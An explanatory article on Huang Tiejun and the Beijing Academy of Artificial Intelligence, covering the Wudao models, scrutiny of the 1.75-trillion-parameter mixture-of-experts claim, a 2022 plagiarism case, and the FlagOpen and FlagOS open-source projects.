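# Huang Tiejun, BAAI's Wudao models and the case for open-source AI in China

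## Huang Tiejun, BAAI and the decision to build large models

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) is a professor at Peking University's School of Computer Science and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (智源研究院, or BAAI), a state-backed non-profit research institute. He ran the institute in 2021, when it announced Wudao (悟道), a family of AI models. BAAI said the second version had 1.75 trillion parameters and presented it as the largest in the world. In 2023 BAAI launched FlagOpen, an open-source collection of models and tools. Huang often speaks in public about the dangers of advanced AI.

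BAAI was founded in November 2018. Zhang Hongjiang, a venture investor who had helped found Microsoft Research Asia and had run the software company Kingsoft, led the project that became the institute. China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government significantly helped to form and fund it. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, called this state support a key difference from OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, which were privately funded. Du also reported that BAAI's leaders could hardly talk for five minutes at their 2021 conference without mentioning OpenAI.

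By then the institute had about a hundred researchers. Many came from Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and they worked in separate laboratories on subjects from deep learning to brain-inspired computing. Scientists from the search company Baidu, the phone maker Xiaomi and the computer-vision firm Megvii sat on the board, and BAAI's partners included ByteDance, Meituan and JD.com. Huang claimed the institute had created a "School of Beijing" in AI research. Its links with the state also helped the Wudao team get access to China's supercomputing clusters, through core members who had worked on national supercomputing projects. Du gave this access as one of the main reasons the team moved so fast. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed organisations, alleging that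 the institute was developing technology for military purposes.

BAAI has both a president who runs it (院长, also translated as dean or principal) and a chairman (理事长), and English-language accounts easily confuse the two. In 2021 Huang was president and Zhang was chairman. Huang already led BAAI in 2020, according to the Economic Observer reporter 任 (2026) in *智源黄铁军：人类与AI就是父母与孩子的关系*. By June 2026 Huang was chairman and Wang Zhongyuan was president, according to *为什么智源是中国AI的黄埔军校？* (2026), a video report from 贝壳财经, the Beijing News's finance desk.

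Tang Jie (唐杰), a Tsinghua computer scientist and BAAI's academic vice president, led the Wudao project, not Huang or Zhang. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* credits him with leading its development, and Synced's *China's GPT-3?* (2021) describes his team as more than 100 scientists from Peking University, Tsinghua, Renmin University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutes.

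### Parameters, pre-training and openness

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as half a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A straight line on a graph, y = ax + b, has two parameters, a and b, and changing either one moves the line. GPT-3, the text-generating model that OpenAI released in May 2020, has 175 billion. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's guess with the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The number of parameters is a good guide to what a model costs to train and run, but a much weaker guide to how well it works. Feng, in *US-China tech war*, gave the 2021 rule of thumb that more parameters generally make a model more sophisticated. Du warned in the same week that the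 numbers "don't tell a full story".

For most of the 2010s, commercial AI consisted of small models, one for each job. Engineers collected examples from the job, labelled each by hand with the right answer, and trained a network on them. A large model (大模型) is a big network that the developer first pre-trains on a mass of general, unlabelled text or images. This data needs no labels because it contains its own answers. For example, the program hides a word, and the network has to predict it. The developer then fine-tunes the network by training it briefly on a small set of examples from a particular job, though sometimes a written instruction is enough. *同一模型完成多场景任务 人工智能大模型或加速技术落地*, in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), compared pre-training to a general undergraduate degree and fine-tuning to graduate school.

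Who can use a trained model depends on what its developer releases. OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters private and sold access through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. A developer who releases open weights lets anyone download the trained parameters, run them on their own machines and fine-tune them, but may still keep the training data and code private. Open source refers to the rights granted by a licence, which allows anyone to use, study, change and share the work. Ordinary software must include its source code to qualify, but writers disagree on whether open-source AI must also include its training data.

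### Huang's case for a few large models

Huang made his case in stages during 2021, starting on 20 March at the launch of Wudao 1.0. He said AI development was moving from 大炼模型 (roughly "everybody smelting models") to 炼大模型 ("smelting big models"), which uses the same four characters in a different order. The first phrase echoes the backyard furnaces of 1958, when villages across China turned scrap into mostly useless steel. According to an account on the developer site SegmentFault, Huang called it an inevitable trend to pool as much data and computing power as possible, train large models in a concentrated way, and let many companies use them.

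At that point this described BAAI's plans more than what it had. Wudao 1.0 consisted of four models, and the largest parameter count Synced gave for any of them was 11.3 billion, about a fifteenth of GPT-3's.

Huang gave the economic argument in October, in the interview with 科技日报. A small model trained for one task generalises poorly, so it has to be trained again for each new use. Each round needs labelled data, and the results are inaccurate in industries that have little of it. The tuning is done by hand, and the people who can do it are scarce and expensive. Huang complained that all this made AI costly to develop and kept small and medium-sized firms from adopting it. With a large model, the developer pays once for the data, computing and specialists. The model can then handle many tasks with little or no fine-tuning, and a small firm can use it directly without hiring a team of algorithm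 engineers.

Huang gave no formula, but the same logic applies in any industry with a high fixed cost. Suppose a small model for one task costs c to build, a large model costs F to train, and adapting the large model to each task costs a. Serving N tasks then costs Nc with small models and F + Na with one large model, so the large model is cheaper once N exceeds F/(c − a). When F is very high, N has to be very high too, and there is only room for a handful of such models.

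This fits a blunter remark Huang made when BAAI presented Wudao 2.0 in June. However many models people build, he said, "it's the biggest, best performing few that eventually get commercialized". Du reported this as Huang's explanation of why BAAI concentrated on big models.

The argument for few models is better than the argument for big ones. Fixed costs explain why firms would share a model, but they do not show that the model with the most parameters will be the best, and every added parameter increases the cost. Zhipu, the company that Tang had co-founded, took part in Wudao 2.0 but soon turned to smaller models because Wudao 2.0 was expensive and slow to train, according to Caixin Global's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026). Late in 2021 it went back above 100 billion parameters because larger models generalised better, and in August 2022 it unveiled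 GLM-130B. Size did matter, then, but at less than a tenth of Wudao 2.0's headline parameter count. Several Chinese developers have since begun building models larger than Wudao 2.0, with five to ten trillion parameters, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried in August 2026.

Concentration also has a drawback, which Huang discussed in the October interview. More than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford, had just published a long report on what they called foundation models, another name for large models. They pointed out that when everyone builds on the same few models, everything built on them inherits their flaws. Huang agreed that this was a problem for the whole field. He blamed the biases of existing models on their training data and proposed improving it. He also proposed more basic research into how the networks work inside,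 and training on a mixture of text, images and video so that one kind of data could correct another. These measures might make flaws rarer, but any that remained would still be passed on to everything built on the models.

This argument does not require the models to be open. A small firm needs only an API to use a large model, and BAAI was planning to provide one. Synced reported in March 2021 that the team meant to build interfaces for companies and individuals. Du reported in June that BAAI would combine them the following year into a platform with commercial potential, as OpenAI had done. Huang made his separate argument for open release during the FlagOpen years.

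### Zhang's power plant and Huang's three models

The best-known image from the Wudao launch is Zhang's comparison of a large model to a power plant. Data is the fuel, Zhang said, and the plant turns it into intelligence. Once every application is connected to the plant, society has a grid for intelligence like the one it has for electricity. The reporter 华 (2021) recorded the comparison at length in *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*. It makes much the same economic point as Huang's remarks about small firms, which may be why the two men's words are easy to confuse. Tang made a more technical argument, telling 科技日报 that bigger models can take in more data and represent more information, so models were bound to become enormous.

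Zhang and Huang differed in emphasis on how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. "The way to artificial general intelligence is big models and big computer", Zhang said in Du's English version. The Chinese wording in 华's report is milder, calling large models plus large computing power *a* feasible path. Huang held that large models alone would not achieve AGI. He explained that Wudao was BAAI's model for information. The institute was also building Tiandao (天道, "the way of heaven") for physics and Tianyan (天演, "natural evolution") for the life sciences. It planned to eventually fuse all three so that AI would work in the physical world as well as inside computers. BAAI counted on help from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which had decades of experience in those sciences.

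Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises an article on the prospect of a "superbrain" that Huang had written in 2015, well before GPT-3. He saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that matched or surpassed the human brain, and he thought the way to build one was to approximate the brain itself, in hardware or in simulation. That view gave him reason to see a text model as one component of a larger system.

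The 2021 plan was vaguest about the fusion, and did not explain how a language model and a physics model would become one system. Work on the separate strands continued. In 2022 BAAI showed a simulation of *C. elegans*, a nematode worm about a millimetre long, with its nervous system and a digital body. By 2026 the institute was working mainly on world models, networks that learn to predict what will happen in physical surroundings so that a robot can act in them. Huang said in 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), an interview from that year's BAAI conference, that this work was still at an early stage.

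### The companies that followed

Chinese commentators call BAAI the Whampoa Academy of AI, after the military school that trained a generation of Chinese commanders in the 1920s, because several founders of AI companies worked or trained there. 任 names Tang of Zhipu, who led Wudao, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi chatbot, who worked on Wudao as a scientist. 任 also lists Liu Zhiyuan, a co-founder of ModelBest, and Zhu Jun, the founder of Shengshu, as people BAAI trained, but doesn't give their roles in Wudao. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and reached a market value of HK$1 trillion that June, according to Caixin Global. Moonshot is worth tens of billions of dollars, according to To Vima.

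Wen Hui, one of the four Wudao 1.0 models, introduced a training method abbreviated GLM. Zhipu still uses those letters in its models' names, including GLM-5.2, which sent the company's shares to the June record.

The stronger claim, that BAAI "incubated" (孵化) Zhipu, Kimi and ModelBest, comes from 贝壳财经. The dates count against this for Zhipu. Tang founded the company in June 2019 with Zhang Peng and Liu Debing, whom he knew from a Tsinghua research group, more than a year before Wudao existed. When BAAI launched Wudao 1.0, it was already discussing applications with outside companies, including Zhipu. To Vima tells the story without mentioning BAAI or Huang. In its account, Tang spun the company out of his Tsinghua laboratory, and Yang, his former student there, returned from a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and helped with Tang's research while he made up his mind to start his own firm. This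 account probably understates BAAI's role, since the institute brought a hundred scientists and national supercomputers to the same work.

Huang now describes a division of labour. He told 智东西 that companies apply mature technology to well-defined problems, while a research institute looks for original methods even when they bring no immediate gain in performance. 贝壳财经 likewise presents BAAI's history as one of leaving proven technology to business and moving on. In 2021, though, BAAI was planning a platform with commercial potential of its own, so both accounts make the division look clearer than it was at the time.

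Huang's personal share of the credit comes from having run BAAI when it decided to build large models. 任 writes that in 2020, when most people knew nothing about large models, BAAI put its main effort and money into them. A public institute could easily have chosen otherwise. But Zhipu also committed fully to large models that year, after GPT-3 appeared, and Tang was involved in both decisions, so it is hard to say who was following whom. Tang had a laboratory, a company and the ambition to match OpenAI, and might well have gone ahead without BAAI, though with fewer people and less computing power. The case for crediting Huang with Moonshot, ModelBest and Shengshu is weaker still. Their founders passed through an institute he headed, but there is no evidence that the companies would not exist otherwise.

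## Wudao 2.0 and the claim of 1.75 trillion parameters

BAAI announced Wudao 2.0 on 1 June 2021, at its annual conference in Beijing. It said the model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Google's Switch Transformer had held the record since January with 1.6 trillion. Tang told the state news agency Xinhua that Wudao 2.0 was "the first trillion scale model in China and the largest in the world", and AI Business' *Chinese AI academics claim to have created the world's largest language model* (2021) repeated his remarks.

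Many reports treated the number as a measure of quality. Feng wrote that BAAI had unveiled the world's most sophisticated language-processing model, ahead of Google's and OpenAI's. Du was more careful about the number but also described a single model that wrote poems and essays, captioned pictures and drew images from a description. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) credited FastMoE, BAAI training software, with helping Wudao break through "foreign technological bottlenecks".

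The comparison with Google was fair, because Switch Transformer and the 1.75-trillion-parameter model are both mixtures of experts, in which each piece of input passes through only a small part of the network. GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every input, so the "ten times" in the headlines came from comparing two different kinds of model.

### How a mixture of experts works

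A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In a dense model every token goes through the same matrices at every layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has a pool of parallel networks, the experts, and a small extra network called the gate. He, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *FastMoE*, set out the usual calculation for a token x:

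1. The gate computes a score for every expert.
2. The program keeps the k experts with the highest scores, where k is often two.
3. Each of those experts processes x. The others do nothing.
4. The layer multiplies each result by that expert's score and adds the results together.

The output is y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), where gᵢ(x) is the score of expert i, Eᵢ(x) is its result, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. If experts 1 and 3 have the highest scores, 0.6 and 0.3, the output is 0.6 times the first result plus 0.3 times the second. Using the scores as weights also makes it possible to train the gate. A bad score makes the output worse, so the training program can trace part of the error back to the gate and adjust it.

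Google already had software for training such models at scale, but it depended on Google's own TPU chips and outsiders could not get it. Jiaao He and colleagues, including Tang and the future Moonshot founder Yang Zhilin, wrote FastMoE for ordinary GPUs, the graphics chips most laboratories use, and for PyTorch, a popular free programming toolkit. They released the code under the Apache-2 open-source licence.

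FastMoE puts different experts on different GPUs and a copy of the gate on every GPU. Each GPU starts with its own share of the text. After the gate scores the tokens, the GPUs exchange counts of the tokens they will send to each expert, so that each GPU can set aside enough memory. They then exchange the tokens themselves, run their experts on the ones they receive, send the results back and restore the original order. Adding GPUs makes room for more experts, and so for a larger model.

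GPUs are fast at multiplying large matrices and slow at handling tokens one by one, so FastMoE groups all the tokens going to the same expert. Jiaao He, its main developer, said in *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021), Zeta Alpha's interview with him and Tang, that this made the work up to 47 times faster. Moving tokens between machines still takes time. In one test, two GPUs together had only half the throughput of one, and going from two to eight raised throughput from 10 to 25 trillion operations per second, well short of a fourfold gain.

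### Why 1.75 trillion was not ten GPT-3s

He and colleagues ran their speed tests with experts made of two matrices, one 1024 by 4096 and the other 4096 by 1024, so each expert had about 8.4 million parameters. They also trained a language model with 96 experts in each layer. A layer with 96 experts of the size used in the speed tests would hold about 805 million parameters. With two experts chosen per token, each token would use only about 16.8 million of them, or one in 48. Doubling the number of experts would bring the layer to 1.6 billion parameters, but each token would still use 16.8 million, plus a slightly larger gate.

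This lets a model reach a very large parameter total with far fewer resources than the number suggests. A year later, Tang's research group, Tsinghua's KEG, explained the Wudao total in *GLM-130B*, a post about its next large model. The team had built the 1.75-trillion-parameter model by starting from a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters and adding 480 experts.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of how many parameters each token used. Suppose the dense model consisted of a shared part s and one expert-sized part e, and the team made 480 versions of e. Then, in billions, s + e = 4.8 and s + 480e = 1,750, which gives about 3.6 for e and 1.2 for s. A token that passes through one expert per layer uses 4.8 billion parameters, and one that passes through two uses about 8.4 billion, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. By this estimate, Wudao 2.0, described as ten times larger than GPT-3,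 did less than a twentieth as much arithmetic on each token.

Other tokens use the parameters that sit idle for one token, so the model as a whole can store more. He and colleagues found that their mixture of experts did better than a dense model needing the same amount of computation. But Tsinghua KEG wrote that such models do worse than dense models of the same total size. Wudao 2.0 could therefore perform anywhere between a dense model of a few billion parameters and one of 1.75 trillion, and only test results could narrow that range. In the Zeta Alpha interview, six weeks after the launch, Tang acknowledged that adding parameters through mixture of experts did not guarantee better performance.

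### What BAAI could show

BAAI's best results were on image tasks. It said that one part of Wudao 2.0 beat OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN, two models that match pictures with text, at searching Microsoft COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. It also said that CogView, which draws pictures from written descriptions, beat OpenAI's DALL-E.

CogView converts pictures into tokens, like words, and learns to continue a caption with the tokens of a fitting picture. It then runs the process in reverse, from picture to caption, to score how well each picture matches, and keeps the best ones. To compare CogView with DALL-E, the team measured how closely the statistics of the generated pictures resembled those of real photographs. CogView was trained on Chinese captions, so the team first had to translate the English ones, which if anything put it at a disadvantage. BAAI put a demonstration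 and the code online, and Tang invited people to try it.

These are good reasons to take BAAI's researchers seriously, but they don't support the 1.75 trillion figure. BAAI claimed to have the world's largest model, yet some of its best evidence came from smaller models that beat larger ones. CogView, which beat DALL-E, has 4 billion parameters, while Du gave DALL-E's count as 13 billion. BAAI also said that its 10-billion-parameter GLM 2.0 matched or beat Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG on several tasks, according to SegmentFault.

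Better support for the number came in April 2022 with BaGuaLu, a system for training mixtures of experts on the New Generation Sunway, a Chinese supercomputer with Chinese-made processors. Its developers came from Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute backed by the Zhejiang provincial government. Their conference paper describes how they used more than 37 million processor cores. *Recent Trends in China’s Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) reports that BaGuaLu trained a model with 14.5 trillion parameters and could train one with up to 174 trillion. The press preferred the larger figure, as in the South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model*, which compared the 174 trillion parameters with the synapses of the human brain.

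BaGuaLu makes it easy to believe that many of the same people had trained a 1.75-trillion-parameter model on the same kind of machine a year earlier, but it doesn't show how good that model was.

### Ding and Xiao's assessment

Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao, political scientists at George Washington University and Columbia University, published their study in April 2023 through the Centre for the Governance of AI. They chose 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. For each model, they recorded the developers, funders, data, computing, size, test scores and terms of access. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories, some of whom had worked on the models, and followed the discussion on Chinese social media.

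They judged that the top Chinese models were not far behind the best Western ones. They were harsher on Wudao 2.0, which they called "overhyped". They pointed out that it was a series of models, whereas the press had implied that one model did everything from writing text to predicting protein shapes. The table gives the sizes of the models they identified, with the 1.75-trillion-parameter model added from Tsinghua KEG.

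| Part of Wudao 2.0 | Developers | Parameters | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen Yuan 2.0 (CPM-2) | Tsinghua, BAAI | 11 billion dense; 198 billion in a mixture-of-experts version | Chinese and English text |
| CogView | Tsinghua, Alibaba, BAAI | 4 billion | Drawing pictures from text |
| Wen Lan 2.0 (BriVL 2.0) | Renmin University and others | 5.3 billion | Matching pictures and text |
| M6 | Tsinghua, Alibaba | 100 billion, mixture of experts | Pictures and text |
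| The 1.75-trillion model | Tang's Wudao team | 1.75 trillion, from a 4.8-billion dense model and 480 experts | Not described in a paper |

The first four rows add up to about 318 billion parameters, so BAAI did not get its 1.75 trillion figure by adding up the models that have papers. The figure belonged to another model, which Tsinghua University connects with Wen Hui, the branch of Wudao that included GLM and CogView. Ding and Xiao were right that the release was a collection, but that does not make the figure false.

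Their most serious complaint was that no paper clearly describes the 1.75-trillion model. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much text it was trained on, how many experts processed each token or what it scored on any test. The other parts in the table do have papers.

Ding and Xiao also doubted some of the comparisons with GPT-3. A language model's score depends on how the tester words the questions and how many worked examples come with them, so two laboratories can get different scores from the same model. At the launch, BAAI said Wudao 2.0 had set records on nine international benchmarks and compared it directly with GPT-3 and other Western models. Tang later admitted that his team had never run GPT-3. It could not access OpenAI's API, so any GPT-3 scores that BAAI used must have come from other people's tests.

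### Whether training was finished

Tang made that admission on the podcast Eye on AI, in an interview with host Craig Smith and the open-source AI researcher Connor Leahy. *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (Thompson, 2022) reproduced the transcript. Tang confirmed that the team had trained its largest model on a Sunway supercomputer, and said it trained models of 10 billion and 100 billion parameters on normal hardware. So although FastMoE had brought mixtures of experts to ordinary GPUs, the record-setting model still needed a national supercomputer.

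He also said that in June 2021 the team had trained a model of 100 trillion parameters. "It's not convergent," he added, meaning that the team had stopped training before the model's error levelled off. "We just proved that we have the ability to do that." He was describing a model more than fifty times larger than Wudao 2.0, though the remark is easy to misapply to the smaller one.

Tang never said whether the 1.75-trillion model had itself converged. When Smith asked if Wudao 2.0 was still training, Tang talked about building a system that would learn continuously, then returned to the 100-trillion model. He said that partner companies were copying the largest model onto hard disks and taking it away, because BAAI found it too expensive to host. The model probably worked, since companies were unlikely to take one that had learned nothing, but how well it worked and how long it had trained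 remain unknown.

The hosting problem also limited who could test the model. AI Business had reported in June that any researcher or company could apply to use it for free. By the time of the interview, BAAI offered API access only to smaller models, and Tang said the largest would follow. He added that a few parts of the source code were not public because they ran only on the supercomputer.

### Parameter count after Chinchilla

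In March 2022 DeepMind published a result that suggested the race to build larger models was partly misguided. The computing needed to train a dense model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by its training tokens, so doubling the parameters on a fixed computing budget means halving the text. DeepMind trained hundreds of models to find the best balance and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on. To demonstrate this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on more than four times as much text as its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher on the same computing budget.

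PanGu-α, a language model from Huawei, shows how misleading a parameter count could be. It had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. But Huawei's team stopped training it after 40 billion tokens, and Ding and Xiao estimated that its training used about a fifth as much computing as GPT-3's. Ding and Xiao also wrote that the race for ever larger models slowed after Chinchilla.

Tang's group, Tsinghua KEG, had trained its dense model GLM-130B on 400 billion tokens by July 2022. The model slightly outscored GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about three-quarters as many parameters. The group estimated from DeepMind's result that a model of this size should ideally be trained on about 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many. It released the trained parameters and the code for repeating its tests, so GLM-130B's comparison with GPT-3 is much easier to check than any BAAI made for the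 1.75-trillion-parameter model.

Chinchilla weakened Huang's case for building the biggest models, though not his economic case for sharing a few of them. Mixture of experts proved a good choice, and developers still use it to build models with a trillion parameters or more, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights are public. They now often report how much of the model is active. *Ling 2.0 and Ling-1T*, for example, gives about 50 billion active parameters per token for a trillion-scale model. If BAAI had published Wudao 2.0's active parameter count in 2021, the comparison with GPT-3 would have looked very different.

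### The plagiarism case

On 26 March 2022, BAAI posted *A Roadmap for Big Model* (Yuan et al., 2022), a survey of large models about 200 pages long with nearly a hundred co-authors. It was apparently BAAI's answer to the Stanford report on foundation models that Huang had discussed the previous October. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 290*, took it as a statement of intent of the kind expected from a big private laboratory such as Microsoft's or Google's.

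Three days after Clark's newsletter came out, *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research* (Carlini, 2022) showed that the survey had copied several paragraphs from a paper Carlini had co-written. He noted the irony that his paper was about removing duplicated text from training data. The survey had also copied from at least a dozen other papers. Carlini wrote that this "isn't the worst thing ever", since the survey's authors had not passed off someone else's method as their own.

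BAAI issued a statement admitting wrongdoing and passed the matter to outside experts for investigation, according to a headline from the Chinese technology site Leiphone that Ding and Xiao cite. Sha Yuan, the survey's first author, withdrew it on 20 April. Chinese journalists suspected that senior researchers had handed the writing to graduate students, some of whom had as little as a week for a whole section. Huang does not appear to have co-written the survey or commented publicly on the matter.

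The copying was in a literature review and does not directly cast doubt on the test results of CogView or CPM-2, which have their own papers. Ding and Xiao took it as a sign that BAAI might struggle to coordinate many collaborators and check the quality of their work. Wudao had depended on the same kind of collaboration, and its weak point was also the written record.

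## FlagOpen and Huang's argument for open source

BAAI launched FlagOpen (飞智) on 28 February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is a free collection of the code, data and tools that developers need to build large models, and BAAI wanted it to become the Linux of the field. Huang's argument at the launch, as Cheng (2023) reported it in *China to launch large-scale model systems amid ChatGPT boom*, had three steps:

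1. ChatGPT is only the tip of an iceberg, and the technology behind it deserves more attention.
2. China should build the complete system of large-model technology, so that it can produce applications as successful as ChatGPT.
3. That system should be "developed by everyone in the open source community", with no single company in control.

In the third step, Huang contrasts Linux with Android. Linus Torvalds released the first version of Linux in 1991, and programmers from competing companies now write and review it together in public. Google built Android, its phone system, on top of Linux and publishes the basic code, but develops most of it internally and decides what goes in. Huang called this the "use of open source", as opposed to real open source. He therefore judges openness by who writes the software and who decides what goes into it, which a licence alone does not determine.

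The first step in the argument is easy to accept. In a June 2023 lecture recorded in *林咏华：打造基座大模型等同于AI中的CPU，以开源、评测推动产业落地* (李, 2023), Lin Yonghua, BAAI's vice-president and chief engineer, listed the underlying technology as models, datasets, data tools, evaluation tools, system software and support for different makers' chips. She said BAAI's mission was to build all of this and release it for commercial use.

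The second step had official support. Mei Jianping of the science ministry told a Beijing forum in May 2023 that China was still well behind in basic algorithms, key hardware and software, and the community around them (彭, 2023, *补齐短板 打造人工智能开源生态*). But that gap doesn't prove the country needs one shared system. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, wrote much of its own training software before its chatbot became a worldwide hit in January 2025. Vincent Caldeira of the American software company Red Hat also questioned whether a country has to own every layer. He argued at a Shanghai forum in July 2026 that open collaboration across borders could give it enough control (环球网, 2026, *WAIC 2026｜全球机构共同推动人工智能开放计算“众智”合作，打造全球 AI 普惠算力生态底座*).

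Others made the case for the third step more fully than Huang did. At the May 2023 forum he spoke in general terms about AI freeing people from intellectual labour, while Wang Huaimin, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that open source had proved highly competitive in everything from chips to databases. Matt White of the Linux Foundation went further at the Shanghai forum, saying that open components had beaten closed, integrated systems in every generation of computing for fifty years. His account leaves out CUDA, Nvidia's closed programming platform, which still dominates AI.

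The comparison to Linux is also imperfect. A programmer can correct one file of Linux, and others can read the change and accept it, but nobody can read billions of parameters and correct a few by hand. Improving a model takes another training run, usually on one organisation's machines, and the original model rarely incorporates changes from the many versions that outsiders fine-tune. In 开源社's report on Chinese open source in 2023, the expert Guo Xue asked whether open models involved any community collaboration at all. Huang's argument is therefore much stronger for the underlying tools than for the models themselves.

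### What FlagOpen contains

FlagOpen has five main parts: models and algorithms, data, evaluation, hardware testing and system software. BAAI doesn't release all of them on the same terms.

| Release | Date | What is public | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlagAI and FlagPerf | In FlagOpen from February 2023 | Code | Mostly Apache-2.0 |
| Aquila-7B | June 2023 | Code and weights | Apache-2.0 for the code; BAAI's own licence for the weights |
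| BGE | From August 2023 | Code and weights | MIT |
| Bunny | 2024 | Code, weights and training data | Apache-2.0, plus the terms of the models and data it builds on |
| FlagGems, part of FlagOS | 2024 | Code | Apache-2.0 |

FlagAI is a toolkit for training and running models. Aquila, a family of Chinese and English language models, was the text part of Wudao 3.0, which BAAI announced in June 2023. Like Wudao 2.0, Wudao 3.0 was a collection of models, including some for images. The Aquila models available to download that month had 7 billion parameters, compared with 1.75 trillion for Wudao 2.0. Companies could use them commercially under BAAI's conditions, but BAAI did not release the training data.

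BAAI's most popular models, the BGE models, are smaller still, and most have only a few hundred million parameters. BGE turns a passage of text into a list of numbers, so that a program can find passages with similar meanings even when they share no words. Chatbots use it to look up documents before they answer. According to Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024), BGE had more downloads than any other Chinese AI model by June 2024, and Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent offered it on their cloud services.

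BAAI also documented its later large models better than Wudao 2.0. It worked with China Telecom to train Tele-FLM, a series of dense models with up to a trillion parameters. For the 52-billion-parameter version, it published the weights, the training settings and curves showing how the error fell during training. Similar curves for Wudao 2.0 would have settled whether that 1.75-trillion-parameter model had finished training.

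The data work began before FlagOpen. In 2021 the Wudao team described WuDaoCorpora, about 3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text from web pages, and released a base version of about 200 gigabytes. In June 2024 BAAI added IndustryCorpus, 3.4 terabytes of Chinese and English text from 18 industries, and the first 3 million entries of InfinityInstruct, a set of example instructions and answers for fine-tuning. By then BAAI counted nearly 90,000 downloads of its 57 datasets, compared with 47.55 million of its models.

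FlagEval, the evaluation part of FlagOpen, tests models with automatic scoring and human judgement. One of its test sets, HalluDial, contains 140,000 chatbot responses for measuring how often models make things up. FlagPerf tests hardware by running the same job on different makers' chips. In an early trial, BAAI and Huawei used it to run ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to MindSpore's *Ascend AI Works with FlagOpen to Promote Foundation Model Ecosystem Innovation*.

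### One software layer for many chips

The system software has since become the most ambitious part. BAAI introduced it as FlagOS in June 2024, with FlagOpen 2.0. Programmers write most AI software for Nvidia's chips, so engineers have to adapt each new model separately to every other kind of chip. With M models and N chips, that means M × N jobs. A shared layer between them reduces this to M + N, because engineers connect each model and each chip only once. For 10 models and 20 chips, the work falls from 200 jobs to 30. 雷峰网's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026) describes the purpose of FlagOS in similar terms.

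The layer breaks a model into operators, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two matrices. FlagGems supplies operators written in Triton, a programming language that OpenAI developed. A compiler called FlagTree translates them into instructions for a particular chip, and FlagCX moves data between chips. Plug-ins connect these tools to software that developers already use, such as PyTorch and vLLM, a program for running language models.

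FlagOS now covers chips from 21 makers, according to *对话智源研究院副院长林咏华* (高, 2026). 钛媒体's *阿里巴巴开源Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B，众智FlagOS社区同步完成多芯片适配* reported that when Alibaba released the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 in August 2026, the FlagOS community had it running on nine makers' chips the same day.

M + N is an ideal, though, because an operator can run correctly on a chip and still be too slow. BAAI uses an AI tool to write many of its operators. 实况网's *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* (2026), a promotional account, reports that the tool wrote 765 operators in one quarter. Only 416 gave accurate results on at least five Chinese chips while reaching 80% of the speed of the chip makers' own versions.

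The benefit may be greatest for older hardware. Companies write off AI chips over about five years, Lin told Gao, while new models appear every month. In one FlagOS test, optimisation roughly doubled the throughput of GLM-5.3-Flash on Huawei's older Ascend 910B, from 8,520 to 17,360 tokens per second. These figures include both input and output tokens, so they don't show that the model generated text twice as fast.

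### Who controls FlagOpen

FlagOpen began as part of a science ministry programme dating from 2021, and BAAI announced more than 30 partner institutes and universities at the launch. By October 2026 Lin was saying more than 100 institutions were building FlagOS together, according to 看点时报's *30多国高校教师齐聚 智源研究院众智FlagOS全球AI开放计算师资发展计划第二期开班* (2026).

Some of these partners do write code. China Telecom's engineers replaced 12 operators while adapting their own model, then contributed the replacements to FlagGems and vLLM. Chip makers contribute less. Lin said that one or two engineers can connect a chip in two or three weeks, after which the FlagOS community handles the updates. This arrangement is attractive to chip makers, but it leaves much of the maintenance to the project's core team.

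Most of those people are from BAAI. Lin founded FlagOS and is its main public voice. Huang objected to control by a company, and BAAI is a non-profit with no chips to sell, so rival chip makers have less reason to distrust it than to distrust one another. Anyone unhappy with BAAI's decisions can copy the code and develop it separately, but the same is true of Android's public code. FlagOpen meets Huang's standard on participation much better than on control, because a state-backed institute controls it much as Google controls Android.

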